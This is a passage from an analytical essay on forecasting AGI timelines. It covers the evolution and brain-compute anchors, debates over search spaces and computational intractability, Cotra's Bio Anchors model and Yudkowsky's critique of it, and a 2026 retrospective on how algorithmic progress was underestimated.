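Starting again from nothing may also be a wasteful response to failure. When Erdil raised this problem online, a commenter answered that many separate runs are much less useful than one long run. The hard-steps model shows why. A simulation has no Sun that will end the experiment, so it can simply run longer. Since the chance of finishing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n while it is small, running k times as long raises it by a factor of k^n. Bringing it from f to roughly even odds takes

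k ≈ (1/f)^(1/n)

Erdil applied this with a figure from Hanson's work on alien civilizations, in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that spreads through space. The run then has to be about 100 times longer with ten hard steps, 2,000 times longer with six, and five million times longer with three. Ahuja and Schmidt give Erdil's correction as at most six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47.

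That limit depends on the figure of one in 10^20, and nothing in Earth's history rules out a much smaller f. Extra time also helps only with steps that evolution can keep attempting, so it wouldn't help a run that had settled early on a nervous system that couldn't evolve into an intelligent one.

Erdil suggested that no correction is needed if everything important for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, since a hard step would normally take longer. But apes already had large, capable brains ten million years ago. Engineers who start without such a brain would have to find one first, and the argument doesn't show that evolving one was easy.

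### Savings from a better search

Other corrections lower the figure. Animal populations are as large as their habitats can support, which may be far more than a search for intelligence needs. Cotra also noted that survival is a noisy test and a designed test could measure the relevant ability more directly. Shulman and Bostrom add that such a test could probably use far fewer operations than simulating a brain for a whole natural life.

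Starting from Cotra's 10^41, the three possible savings that Shulman and Bostrom mention would have very different consequences:

| Savings (orders of magnitude) | Computation still needed (FLOP) | Years from Grok 4 at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 13 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 6 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 0 |

The last row is hard to believe. The supercomputer Frontier performs 10^16 FLOP in about six thousandths of a second, and researchers have run evolutionary programs far longer than that without producing AGI. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude make more sense when applied to the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, where they would reduce 3 × 10^51 FLOP to 3 × 10^26, slightly less than Grok 4's training used. But ten of those orders come from using the simplest neuron model instead of the most detailed one. An estimate that starts with the simplest model already includes that saving, so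 subtracting all 25 orders from it counts those ten twice.

The anchor matters less as the computation one expects to save increases. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient compared with other methods that he reduced the anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%.

### Is the figure an upper bound?

Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to get a similar result from a process like evolution. A best guess for the computation evolution used is 10^41 FLOP, but the true figure could be several orders of magnitude higher or lower. Only the amount people would need can be used to judge whether a given amount of computation would be enough for AGI.

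Sempere accepts that someone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence. This is true of 10^41 FLOP only if a crude model of the neuron is good enough and simulating the world doesn't take much more computation than simulating the brains. If either condition fails, savings in computation elsewhere might make up the difference, since Shulman and Bostrom consider savings of ten orders of magnitude possible. Evolution must also have had reasonable odds of getting from simple nervous systems to human minds. If it didn't, no plausible saving would be enough, because f could be almost arbitrarily small. People who accept the Self-Indication Assumption can largely dismiss this possibility, but others can't.

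Karnofsky treats the evolution anchor as the high-end milestone in Bio Anchors. Someone who grants these conditions can use it as an upper bound if they also assume that programmers would know how to set up the search. The programmers would need a way to encode brains that includes designs as good as ours, and tests that reward the right improvements. Without these, a program could use 10^41 FLOP and still not evolve a brain as good as ours.

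## How large the space of designs is, and how it is searched

How programmers encode designs determines a program's search space, meaning the designs it can represent and the changes that turn one into another. The space has to contain a workable design that the program can reach without testing every design.

It is hard to define a space of designs that contains an AGI and is also small enough to search. Suppose a search program can vary only the number of layers in a neural network, from 1 to 100, and the learning rate, which has 100 possible values. It can test all 10,000 candidates, but probably none of them is an AGI. Now suppose it can write any program up to a megabyte long. If an AGI can be that small, the space contains one, along with roughly 10^2,400,000 other programs.

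Researchers who automate the design of neural networks usually keep the search space small. Their programs arrange components already known to work, or adjust a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts this kind of search as realistic. Some researchers have let programs evolve both a network's wiring and its learning rules. That space is far larger, and the results rarely match those of conventional methods on well-defined tasks.

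### Why a computing budget is not enough

In a 2022 review of Bio Anchors, Jennifer Lin used this problem to argue against treating the evolution anchor (about 10^41 FLOP) as an upper bound. Set out in steps, her objection runs:

1. Engineers may one day be able to afford as much computation as evolution used.
2. A search with that much computation will find AGI only if its space contains a design that can scale up to AGI.
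3. The search must also be able to reach that design before the computation runs out.
4. Nobody knows how to specify a space that meets both conditions.
5. So the date when the computation becomes affordable is not a bound on the date of AGI.

The fourth step is the one to dispute. One could argue that today's neural networks already form a suitable space. The universal approximation theorem is sometimes cited in support, but it implies only that a large enough network of even a simple kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. A training procedure might never find that approximation. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also distinguishes what a network can represent from what training can find. He finds that many doubts about language models, however they are worded, come down to whether a model can learn an ability from a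 feasible amount of data.

Lin also thought the simple networks covered by the theorem were too limited, because they have no memory to use while working on a problem. She acknowledged that this objection doesn't apply to every kind of network in use, and that she had not shown that the other kinds would fail.

Engineers could also search the same space that evolution did, which consists of DNA and the chemistry that turns it into animals. That space certainly contains a working design, but searching it faithfully would require simulating the chemistry, which would take at least 10^60 FLOP by the molecule-by-molecule estimate discussed earlier. That much computation is infeasible, and the spaces that are feasible to search are not known to contain a working design. The evolutionary programs that people write are heavily simplified, with small populations, strong selection and usually a direct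 translation from each gene to a feature of the design. They have not reproduced anything like the transition from single cells to animals.

One reader of Lin's review objected that the first AGI probably won't resemble a brain, so engineers needn't worry about leaving brains out of the space of designs they search. The reader may be right, but evolution is evidence only that brain-like designs work. Anyone who relies on other designs needs some other reason to think that the space contains one that works.

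Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that Lin had described a real possibility but had given it too much weight. In his summary, the brain might depend on some special architecture outside the space of current algorithms. People trying to evolve that architecture might search a space too narrow to include it, or one so wide that they would never find it even with 10^44 FLOP. He thought Lin considered this about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%. He considered even 5% generous, given the history of AI and what we know about the brain.

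These were impressions, and he suspected that the dispute came down to different intuitions. The choice of figure still makes a large difference to a forecast. Someone otherwise certain that evolution's budget would be enough should be only 50% confident given the first figure, but 95% confident given the last. Kokotajlo chose a low figure mostly because AI research has succeeded, which is the kind of support from outside evolution that Shulman and Bostrom said the evolutionary argument needs.

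### The genome as a limit on the design

A more specific reason for optimism is that the human genome, evolution's design for a human, fits in a small file. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

The architecture of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could hold about 280 terabytes of information, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. That is about 400,000 times what the genome can hold, so evolution can't have specified the cortex connection by connection. It must have found compact rules for growing a brain, and it left much of the detail to experience.

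In 2024, Anthony Zador, Alexei Koulakov and two colleagues at the laboratory tried something similar with artificial networks. Their algorithm compresses a network's connections into a much smaller set of rules, which then generate a new network. Without further training, the new networks recognized images almost as well as leading conventionally trained ones and could play video games such as Space Invaders.

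Zador suggests that the genome's small capacity may have helped make us intelligent by forcing brains to rely on general rules and quick learning. The experiment is consistent with that idea, but the compact rules worked only after the researchers trained them. Koulakov says that present technology cannot yet match the brain's degree of compression.

The genome may look like a limit on how much engineers have to discover, but there are two problems with using it that way. The first is that a file's length depends on the machine that reads it. A single short instruction can draw a detailed picture if the computer already has the right software. DNA needs an egg cell to read it, and the laws of chemistry to fold its proteins. The child then needs years of experience, including other people who talk to it. An engineer would have to replace whatever parts of this matter for intelligence, and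 the 775 megabytes include none of them. (An engineer can also leave out the parts that build a liver, so the correction doesn't all go one way.)

The other problem is that even a short description can be very hard to find. There are 2^n strings of n bits. If testing a string took one operation, 10^41 operations would be enough to try every string of 136 bits, which is 17 bytes. A blind search of that size could not try every string of one kilobyte, let alone 775 megabytes.

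Blind search is the worst case. At the other extreme, if the effect of each bit in the genome could be judged separately, a searcher could try 0 and 1 in each position and keep the better one, which would take only about 12 billion tests for the entire genome. Evolution worked somewhere between these extremes, depending on how smoothly small improvements led to larger ones, and we can't infer where from the length of the genome.

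### Is AGI an especially hard design to find?

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, suggests that the path may not have been smooth. She argues there is a significant chance that finding an AGI program from scratch is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows too fast for any realistic computer.

Her measure of difficulty is Levin-Kolmogorov complexity. To find the complexity of a piece of code x, consider every program p that could produce it. Let L(p) be the length of p in bits and T(p) the number of steps it runs for. The complexity of x is the smallest possible value of

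L(p) + log T(p)

A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs, so a 1,000-bit program that runs for about a trillion (2^40) steps scores 1,040. The score measures how hard a program is to find by exhaustive search, because trying programs in order of score takes roughly 2^score steps. With 10^41 operations, the search reaches a score of about 136.

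Kosoy conjectures that programs with a high degree of general intelligence have high complexity in this sense. She acknowledges that her reasons are only suggestive. One is a comparison with NP-complete problems, such as some kinds of scheduling, for which a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. She writes that AGI would be a similar "magic wand" because you could give it any problem.

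She also considers Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data seen so far. It becomes computable if each program may run for at most T steps, but checking all of them takes about T × 2^T steps, or about 10^32 for T = 100.

Humans are generally intelligent without solving these problems exactly, so intelligence can't require exact solutions. Kosoy accepts this, but her conjecture is about finding the program, which could be extremely hard even if running it takes little computation.

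If finding AGI is that hard, evolution should have failed too. Kosoy answers with the observation selection effect, since in an infinite universe evolution succeeds somewhere however poor the odds. Her measure implies fairly directly that evolution had either a complicated start or a great deal of luck if the score is high, because a process that starts from a short program and dependably produces AGI within 10^41 steps is itself a short recipe for AGI, with a low score.

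The timing of human evolution is a problem for this view, since a very improbable step is unlikely to happen soon after it becomes possible. Kosoy therefore divides intelligence into two modules. She proposes that the hard one appeared by luck in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee, and that ordinary selection then quickly improved the easy one. The hard module could have appeared at any time after its preconditions were in place. The latest precondition she can think of is hands, which she dates to about 100 million years ago, so the wait could have been long. If she is right, engineers would have to copy the hard module from the brain and could improve only the easy one.

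Readers found several weaknesses. One pointed out that a problem can become exponentially harder with size and still be manageable at the size that matters. Kosoy agreed that human-level AGI might be feasible for this reason. Another noted that chimpanzees already solve problems and recognize themselves, so the hard step may have come earlier than Kosoy supposed. She wasn't confident about its date. A third thought complexity theory was a poor guide to reaching a fixed level of intelligence, since any program that works will do, even if it isn't the shortest. Kosoy later added that her treatment of the selection effect was "unforgivably oversimplified". Her argument coherently explains how AGI could run on little compute and still be nearly impossible to find, but there is little evidence that it is true.

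### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce AGI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that building human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

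"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose behavior is slightly more human-like than chance.

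Suppose that it takes n bits to describe a situation s. Let B be the set of possible behaviors and B_s the smaller set of behaviors that a human might show in s. A random choice is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/n^d for some fixed number d. If n is 1,000, d is 1, and one of two possible behaviors is human-like, the program has to be right only 50.1% of the time. The learning method also needs only a similarly small chance of success.

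The proof is by contradiction and has four steps:

1. It starts from a problem named Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. You receive examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. You have to determine which is the case.
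2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a practical learning method. Give it the examples, let it produce a program, and test that program on new examples. Repeat this many times.
3. If the best program beats guessing, the first case holds. If none does, the second case almost certainly holds.
4. This would be a practical way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since no such way exists, Dr. Ingenia's learning method can't exist either.

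*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the second step fails. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and a method that learns human behavior well may fail on others. If her method must work on every such pattern, the proof succeeds but shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

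He illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. If you replace human behavior in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then imply that no practical method can learn to classify those photographs, although a neural network did so in 2012.

Networks can learn to classify photographs because photographs are highly structured and the networks have a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. Human behavior is also highly structured. For example, a model of how people play chess can rule out every illegal move. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behavior mathematically and then show that no learning method has an inductive bias that suits it.

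One could try to repair the proof by finding an unlearnable part of human behavior, but it would have to be a part that matters to intelligence. Guerzhoy considers people who encode messages with a secret random key. No program could learn to predict the coded messages without the key, but nobody would take that as a failure of intelligence.

His objection is convincing, though it doesn't show that learning will produce AGI, and he doesn't claim that it does. The search could still fail because engineers never find the right inductive biases for general intelligence. Neither side has proved or ruled this out.

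In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues from evolution. Claims of intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved view that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. If physical processes cannot tractably produce beings with human language, he says, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely event that we observe through a selection effect. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP is more sensible than believing in such an unlikely event.

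Kosoy accepts the unlikely event that he rejects. But his reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests that denying that producing such beings is intractable would be easier than taking either position. A problem can be intractable in general even when the highly structured case that matters is tractable.

### How AI researchers have searched so far

Researchers have explored neural network designs for decades, and their results give some evidence of how the space of designs is arranged. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where improvements in algorithms came from. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving it about every nine months. Cotra had assumed a much slower rate, with a halving every two years.

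They took innovations out of small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten. Others from the literature added less than another factor of ten. They then trained Transformers at several sizes, and did the same with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one item at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. By extrapolating to the largest training runs, they could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to the Transformer.

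The extrapolation leaves the exact figure uncertain, but if one design accounts for most of the gain, past progress is a less reliable guide to future progress than a smooth trend suggests, because the next such design could come next year or in thirty years. The Transformer's advantage was smaller at small sizes. A design that helps only at large sizes could fail the tests on small models that developers do before a large run.

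Other evidence suggests that good components are fairly easy to find. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of neural networks that different research groups invented three to five times each. They include attention, which lets a network select the relevant parts of its input, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Under a stricter rule requiring different fields of application and no shared authors, attention and gating each still had four separate origins.

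This resembles the argument from octopuses and crows, but the inventions are much less independent than those animals. AI researchers read each other's papers and attend the same conferences, so Spiro treats his counts as upper bounds. He is an independent researcher and the preprint's sole author. Even if the counts are right, they cover only components that people have found, so they can't include one that AGI needs but nobody has thought of.

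Spiro also collected 935 experiments in which researchers had removed or changed one part of a network. In the 568 cases where they removed a part completely, performance fell in 68%, hardly changed in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms he compared, between 3% and 5% of mutations were helpful. He attributes the difference to engineers testing changes they expect to help, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help.

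That explanation is plausible, but these data support it only weakly. A language model extracted 795 of the 935 results from published papers, and 15.3% of those were improvements, compared with none of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand. Removing a part from a finished network is also different from trying a new idea, so the 13% doesn't measure how often new ideas work.

### AI systems as the searchers

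Language models have recently begun to propose the designs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model suggests changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each version, and the model builds on the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. It also sped up part of the code used to train Google's language models, which cut their training time by about 1%.

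A language model trained on a great deal of human code tends to suggest changes that a programmer might try, rather than random ones, so most of the hopeless candidates never come up. This makes a very large search space more manageable, although the system may also miss designs that no programmer would consider. The system still needs an automatic test to score each candidate. Counting an algorithm's multiplications takes an instant, but nobody has a quick and reliable way to score how close a program is to general intelligence.

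Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to network design in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments, and they reported 106 designs that performed better than earlier ones. All of them were versions of linear attention, which takes less computation than the attention used in Transformers. Critics thought the title was greatly overstated, because the improvements were modest and the models were small. Gains in small models are weak evidence about large ones, given what Gundlach and colleagues found about size.

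AI companies say that their systems now do much of their research work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second is based on ratings made by its own models. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

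In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they do suggest that, in mid-2026, agents were better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts would accept. Finding a new route to AGI depends on both abilities.

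Even very good automated researchers would speed up only part of the search. Suppose half of a project's time goes into thinking and programming, and the other half into waiting for training runs. If AI made the first half instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. To gain more, the AI would have to choose better experiments, so that the project needed fewer runs.

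## Estimates that use the brain as the measure, and how they turned out

Many forecasters start from the finished brain instead of estimating the search. They estimate how fast the brain computes, assume a machine of about that speed could do what it does, and project when one will be affordable. This method turns a vague question into one about computer prices, but it assumes someone will know how to program the machine by then.

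### Moravec's forecast

Moravec made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 1988, in his book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would be that fast before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

People often remember this as a forecast of human-level AI by about 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) treats it that way. Commenters objected that Moravec had only predicted when the hardware would arrive. One quoted another passage from the book, in which he put "human equivalence" 40 years away, in 2028. The AI researcher Paul Christiano read him as expecting major effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

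The hardware arrived. The supercomputer Frontier is about 170,000 times as fast as Moravec's humanlike computer.

Moravec's calculation leaves out training, because it gives the speed of a mind that has already learned what it knows. A machine of that speed would need decades to learn what an adult knows, even if it learned as efficiently as a person. To finish in a few months, it would have to run perhaps a hundred times faster. The calculation also leaves out the research needed to find an algorithm that learns that efficiently. According to one commenter, Moravec treated fast hardware in a 1998 version of his argument as something researchers need before they can really begin, and gave no date for when they would finish.

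Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) defends a 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. He thought most people assume that human-level AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. He expected transformative AI around 2060, and compared with that date, he found the forecast impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan for building.

### How fast a brain computes

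In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith examined several ways of converting a brain's activity into FLOP/s. One is to multiply the number of signals that cross synapses each second, about 10^13 to 10^15, by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and less than 10% likely that matching them would take more than 10^21.

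Moravec's figure is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The uncertainty is large, but if affordable computation grows tenfold every few years, an error of a factor of 100 moves the forecast date by only perhaps a decade. Carlsmith also assumed the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

### The six anchors

Cotra's Bio Anchors report, also from 2020, tries to include the training that Moravec left out. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew, she used six biological comparisons, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

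| Anchor | Typical requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that no realistic amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Summaries of the report differ slightly. For example, the French AI safety center CeSIA gives 10^32 for the short horizon.

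The anchors differ mainly in how much of the search they assume someone has already done.

The **lifetime anchor** starts from the computation a brain performs while growing up, which Cotra counts as the first 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, which Frontier could perform in a week. Cotra's typical figure is ten thousand times higher because she did not expect human designs to be as efficient as the brain. The anchor still assumes that researchers will have a learning algorithm roughly comparable to the one a child is born with, so it leaves out almost all the computation used to find it.

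For the **neural network** estimate, Cotra assumed that developers would train a network about as powerful as a brain, using methods like those of 2020. Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from the pattern in existing networks. She also needed to know how much computation each example takes, which depends on the effective horizon length. Epoch AI defines this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse.

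If judging a change takes a million seconds of activity (about 12 days) instead of one second, each example requires a million times as much computation, because the network has to run for that whole time. The short and long horizons in the table differ by that factor. These anchors assume that ordinary training will produce the necessary abilities once the network is large enough, without developers having to discover a new kind of learning.

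The genome contains much less information than a brain's wiring, so the genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Training it is a little like evolving a genome, because each set of parameter values takes a long time to test. Researchers still have to find a way to grow a capable system from such a compact description.

**Evolution.** The largest estimate includes evolution's whole search, but assumes that programmers can set up something like it.

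### From computation to a date

Cotra turned these requirements into dates in four steps:

1. She combined the anchors into one spread of probability over the FLOP required in 2020.
2. She lowered the requirement over time, because researchers find better methods. For the lifetime anchor it halved every 3.5 years, and for the short-horizon and genome anchors every 3 years, until the savings reached a limit of two or three orders of magnitude.
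3. She estimated the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year, from the price of computation and how much developers would be willing to spend.
4. The forecast for a year is the probability that the run developers can afford is at least as large as the run they need.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Because Cotra set aside 10%, the probability could never exceed 90%, however cheap computation became.

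Cotra also tried more pessimistic assumptions about hardware, in which the cost of computation halves only every 3.5 years and hardware never becomes more than 10,000 times as efficient as it was. The forecast still gave a 50% chance by 2100, as Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* points out.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the work, Cotra called the numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the main charts without context. She said the model estimates when enough computation will be affordable, which could come before or after transformative AI. She expected the model to be too optimistic in the short run, because developers might lack training data or need time for testing, and too pessimistic by 2075, because someone would probably have found another way to build transformative AI. She treated the result as a rough central estimate.

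### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks this style of forecasting is unsound. He points out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once people can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thinks comparing computation is just as misguided, because evolution and human researchers use computation so differently that even a perfect count of evolution's operations would be irrelevant to how much researchers need.

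He also applies this to the neural-network anchors, which depend on quantities such as the number of adjustable connections in a network and the number of examples needed to train it. The first AGI might not have those properties, especially if an important part of it isn't a neural network. In that case, estimating the quantities more carefully wouldn't improve the forecast.

Karnofsky replies that Bio Anchors can still give a soft upper bound. By the time developers can afford an expensive route, somebody will probably have used either that route or a cheaper one that may not resemble anything in Cotra's calculations.

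He also answers the comparison with power in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously under certain conditions, including that AI systematically improves as it uses more power in some meaningful sense, and that it began to show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power. He thinks computation is a much better candidate for the measure.

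One commenter described evolution and human research as two paths through a space of designs, and said that Karnofsky had to show how the length of one path is evidence about the length of the other. But an upper bound can hold even if the paths are completely different, as long as engineers can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Karnofsky thinks there is good reason to believe they can.

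The commenter agreed that a detailed enough simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought the bound was too large to affect any forecast. Karnofsky replied that even the evolution anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

Whether the compute-heavy route would work at all is harder to judge. Yudkowsky suspected that the design of the GPT language models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that a fairly similar design, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender. Lin's objection that nobody knows how to specify the right space of designs raises the same problem for the evolution anchor.

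Language models have since improved far beyond GPT-3, so Yudkowsky's guess looks too pessimistic. This is an imperfect test of his guess, because developers enlarged the old design but also made other changes, such as training models to spend more computation on a problem before answering.

Karnofsky's defense supports an upper bound better than a central estimate, because engineers could at any time find a route that needs less compute. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against 2052 as a best guess than against the claim that it would be surprising if AGI hadn't arrived by 2100.

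Karnofsky formed his probabilities partly by judgment. Based on Bio Anchors, he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally call that a 60% to 65% chance of arrival by then, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. He put the chance of arrival by 2036 at at least 10%.

He also contrasts Bio Anchors with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out obstacles such as a lack of training data. A reviewer of Cotra's draft made the opposite comparison, because anyone who considers data the main obstacle can raise the requirement and change how fast it falls. The user still has to supply those new numbers, however.

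### Did everyone just say "thirty years"?

Yudkowsky also mentions Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that every AI forecast puts success thirty years away. A forecast made in 2020 with a median around 2050 fits this rule. He suggests that a model with so many uncertain inputs can easily produce a date people already find comfortable.

Karnofsky replied that his own median forecast for transformative AI was forty years away, and that some people who used the same framework expected it within fifteen. A commenter fitted a trend line to past forecasts, and it predicted a gap of more than thirty years for Bio Anchors. The fit to Platt's Law looked better after he removed every forecast later than 2100, though he admitted that this cutoff was arbitrary.

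Karnofsky also answered that if AGI does arrive between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, then people who said "a few decades" in the late twentieth century were right. A long run of similar forecasts is evidence of a shared habit, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were all wrong.

### Faster machines and better methods

The argument over Bio Anchors also raised the question of how much AI progress comes from hardware. Shulman argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that computation deserves the most attention because it had changed the most, growing by many orders of magnitude while the human labor applied to AI had grown by only a few.

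Kosoy objected that algorithms keep improving even when the number of researchers stays constant, because the same people keep making discoveries. The number of researchers affects how quickly methods improve. She doubted that any reasonable increase in computation would let old game-playing methods match AlphaGo, or let the simple chatbots of the 1960s match GPT-3.

Christiano described a chess experiment that supports both of them. It compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. A team in 1995 could have won with about a fiftieth of the computation if it had the later software, or at far less than a thousandth of the cost if it had later hardware, so hardware mattered more by this measure.

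Better software looks much more important if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, because old chess programs gain so little from even very large amounts of computation. AGI may be similar. If the methods of 2020 could not reach it at any affordable scale, its date depends mostly on when someone finds better methods, which can't be forecast from hardware prices.

### How the inputs turned out

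Six years later, in a 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared some of Cotra's inputs with what had happened. He relied heavily on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) and data from Epoch AI. He measured progress in effective computation, which is the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A run with ten times as many FLOP and algorithms three times as efficient counts as thirty times larger.

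Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Larger training runs contributed a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of three. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Alexander considers her forecasts of spending and hardware prices fairly accurate, although she left out the trend toward longer training runs.

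He gives 3.6 both for the total growth Cotra expected and for the growth in computation that occurred, so one of the figures may be a slip. Crox uses 2.5-fold for the original version of a later model by Tom Davidson and about twelvefold for the updated one. The choice matters a great deal over the twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander says developers had to cross. The number of years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

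| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival if the count starts in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 | 2031 |

The slowest rate gives a date close to Cotra's median of 2052, which suggests that 2.5 describes the old assumptions better than 3.6. Either way, faster growth moves the date at least a decade earlier.

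### Why the estimate of better methods was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, which found that the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The computation required had halved about every 16 months.

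She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers can repeatedly test an image classifier and improve it directly, but they can't do that with a system nobody has built. A transformative system might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

This adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the evidence Cotra started with accounts for the rest. Halving the requirement every 16 months makes algorithms 1.7 times as efficient each year, so her estimate would still have been well below threefold if she had used that rate unchanged.

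Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple savings. Improvements at the frontier of AI can be much larger, and later research found that measured rates of progress differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

By Alexander's account, the largest error in Bio Anchors was its estimate of how fast researchers would find better methods. By Crox's figures, the errors in Davidson's model were more even, with the growth rates for training computation and algorithms both too low by a factor of somewhat more than two. The model had training computation growing a little under twofold a year, compared with four- to fivefold in Epoch's data, and algorithmic growth of about 1.2-fold, compared with threefold.

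Crox warns that the gains from better algorithms and more computation may not simply multiply, and that an improvement found in one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness before the outcome was known, remarking that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Hobbhahn correctly expected faster progress, though he had two more years of data. He also criticized the model for using single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. That made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

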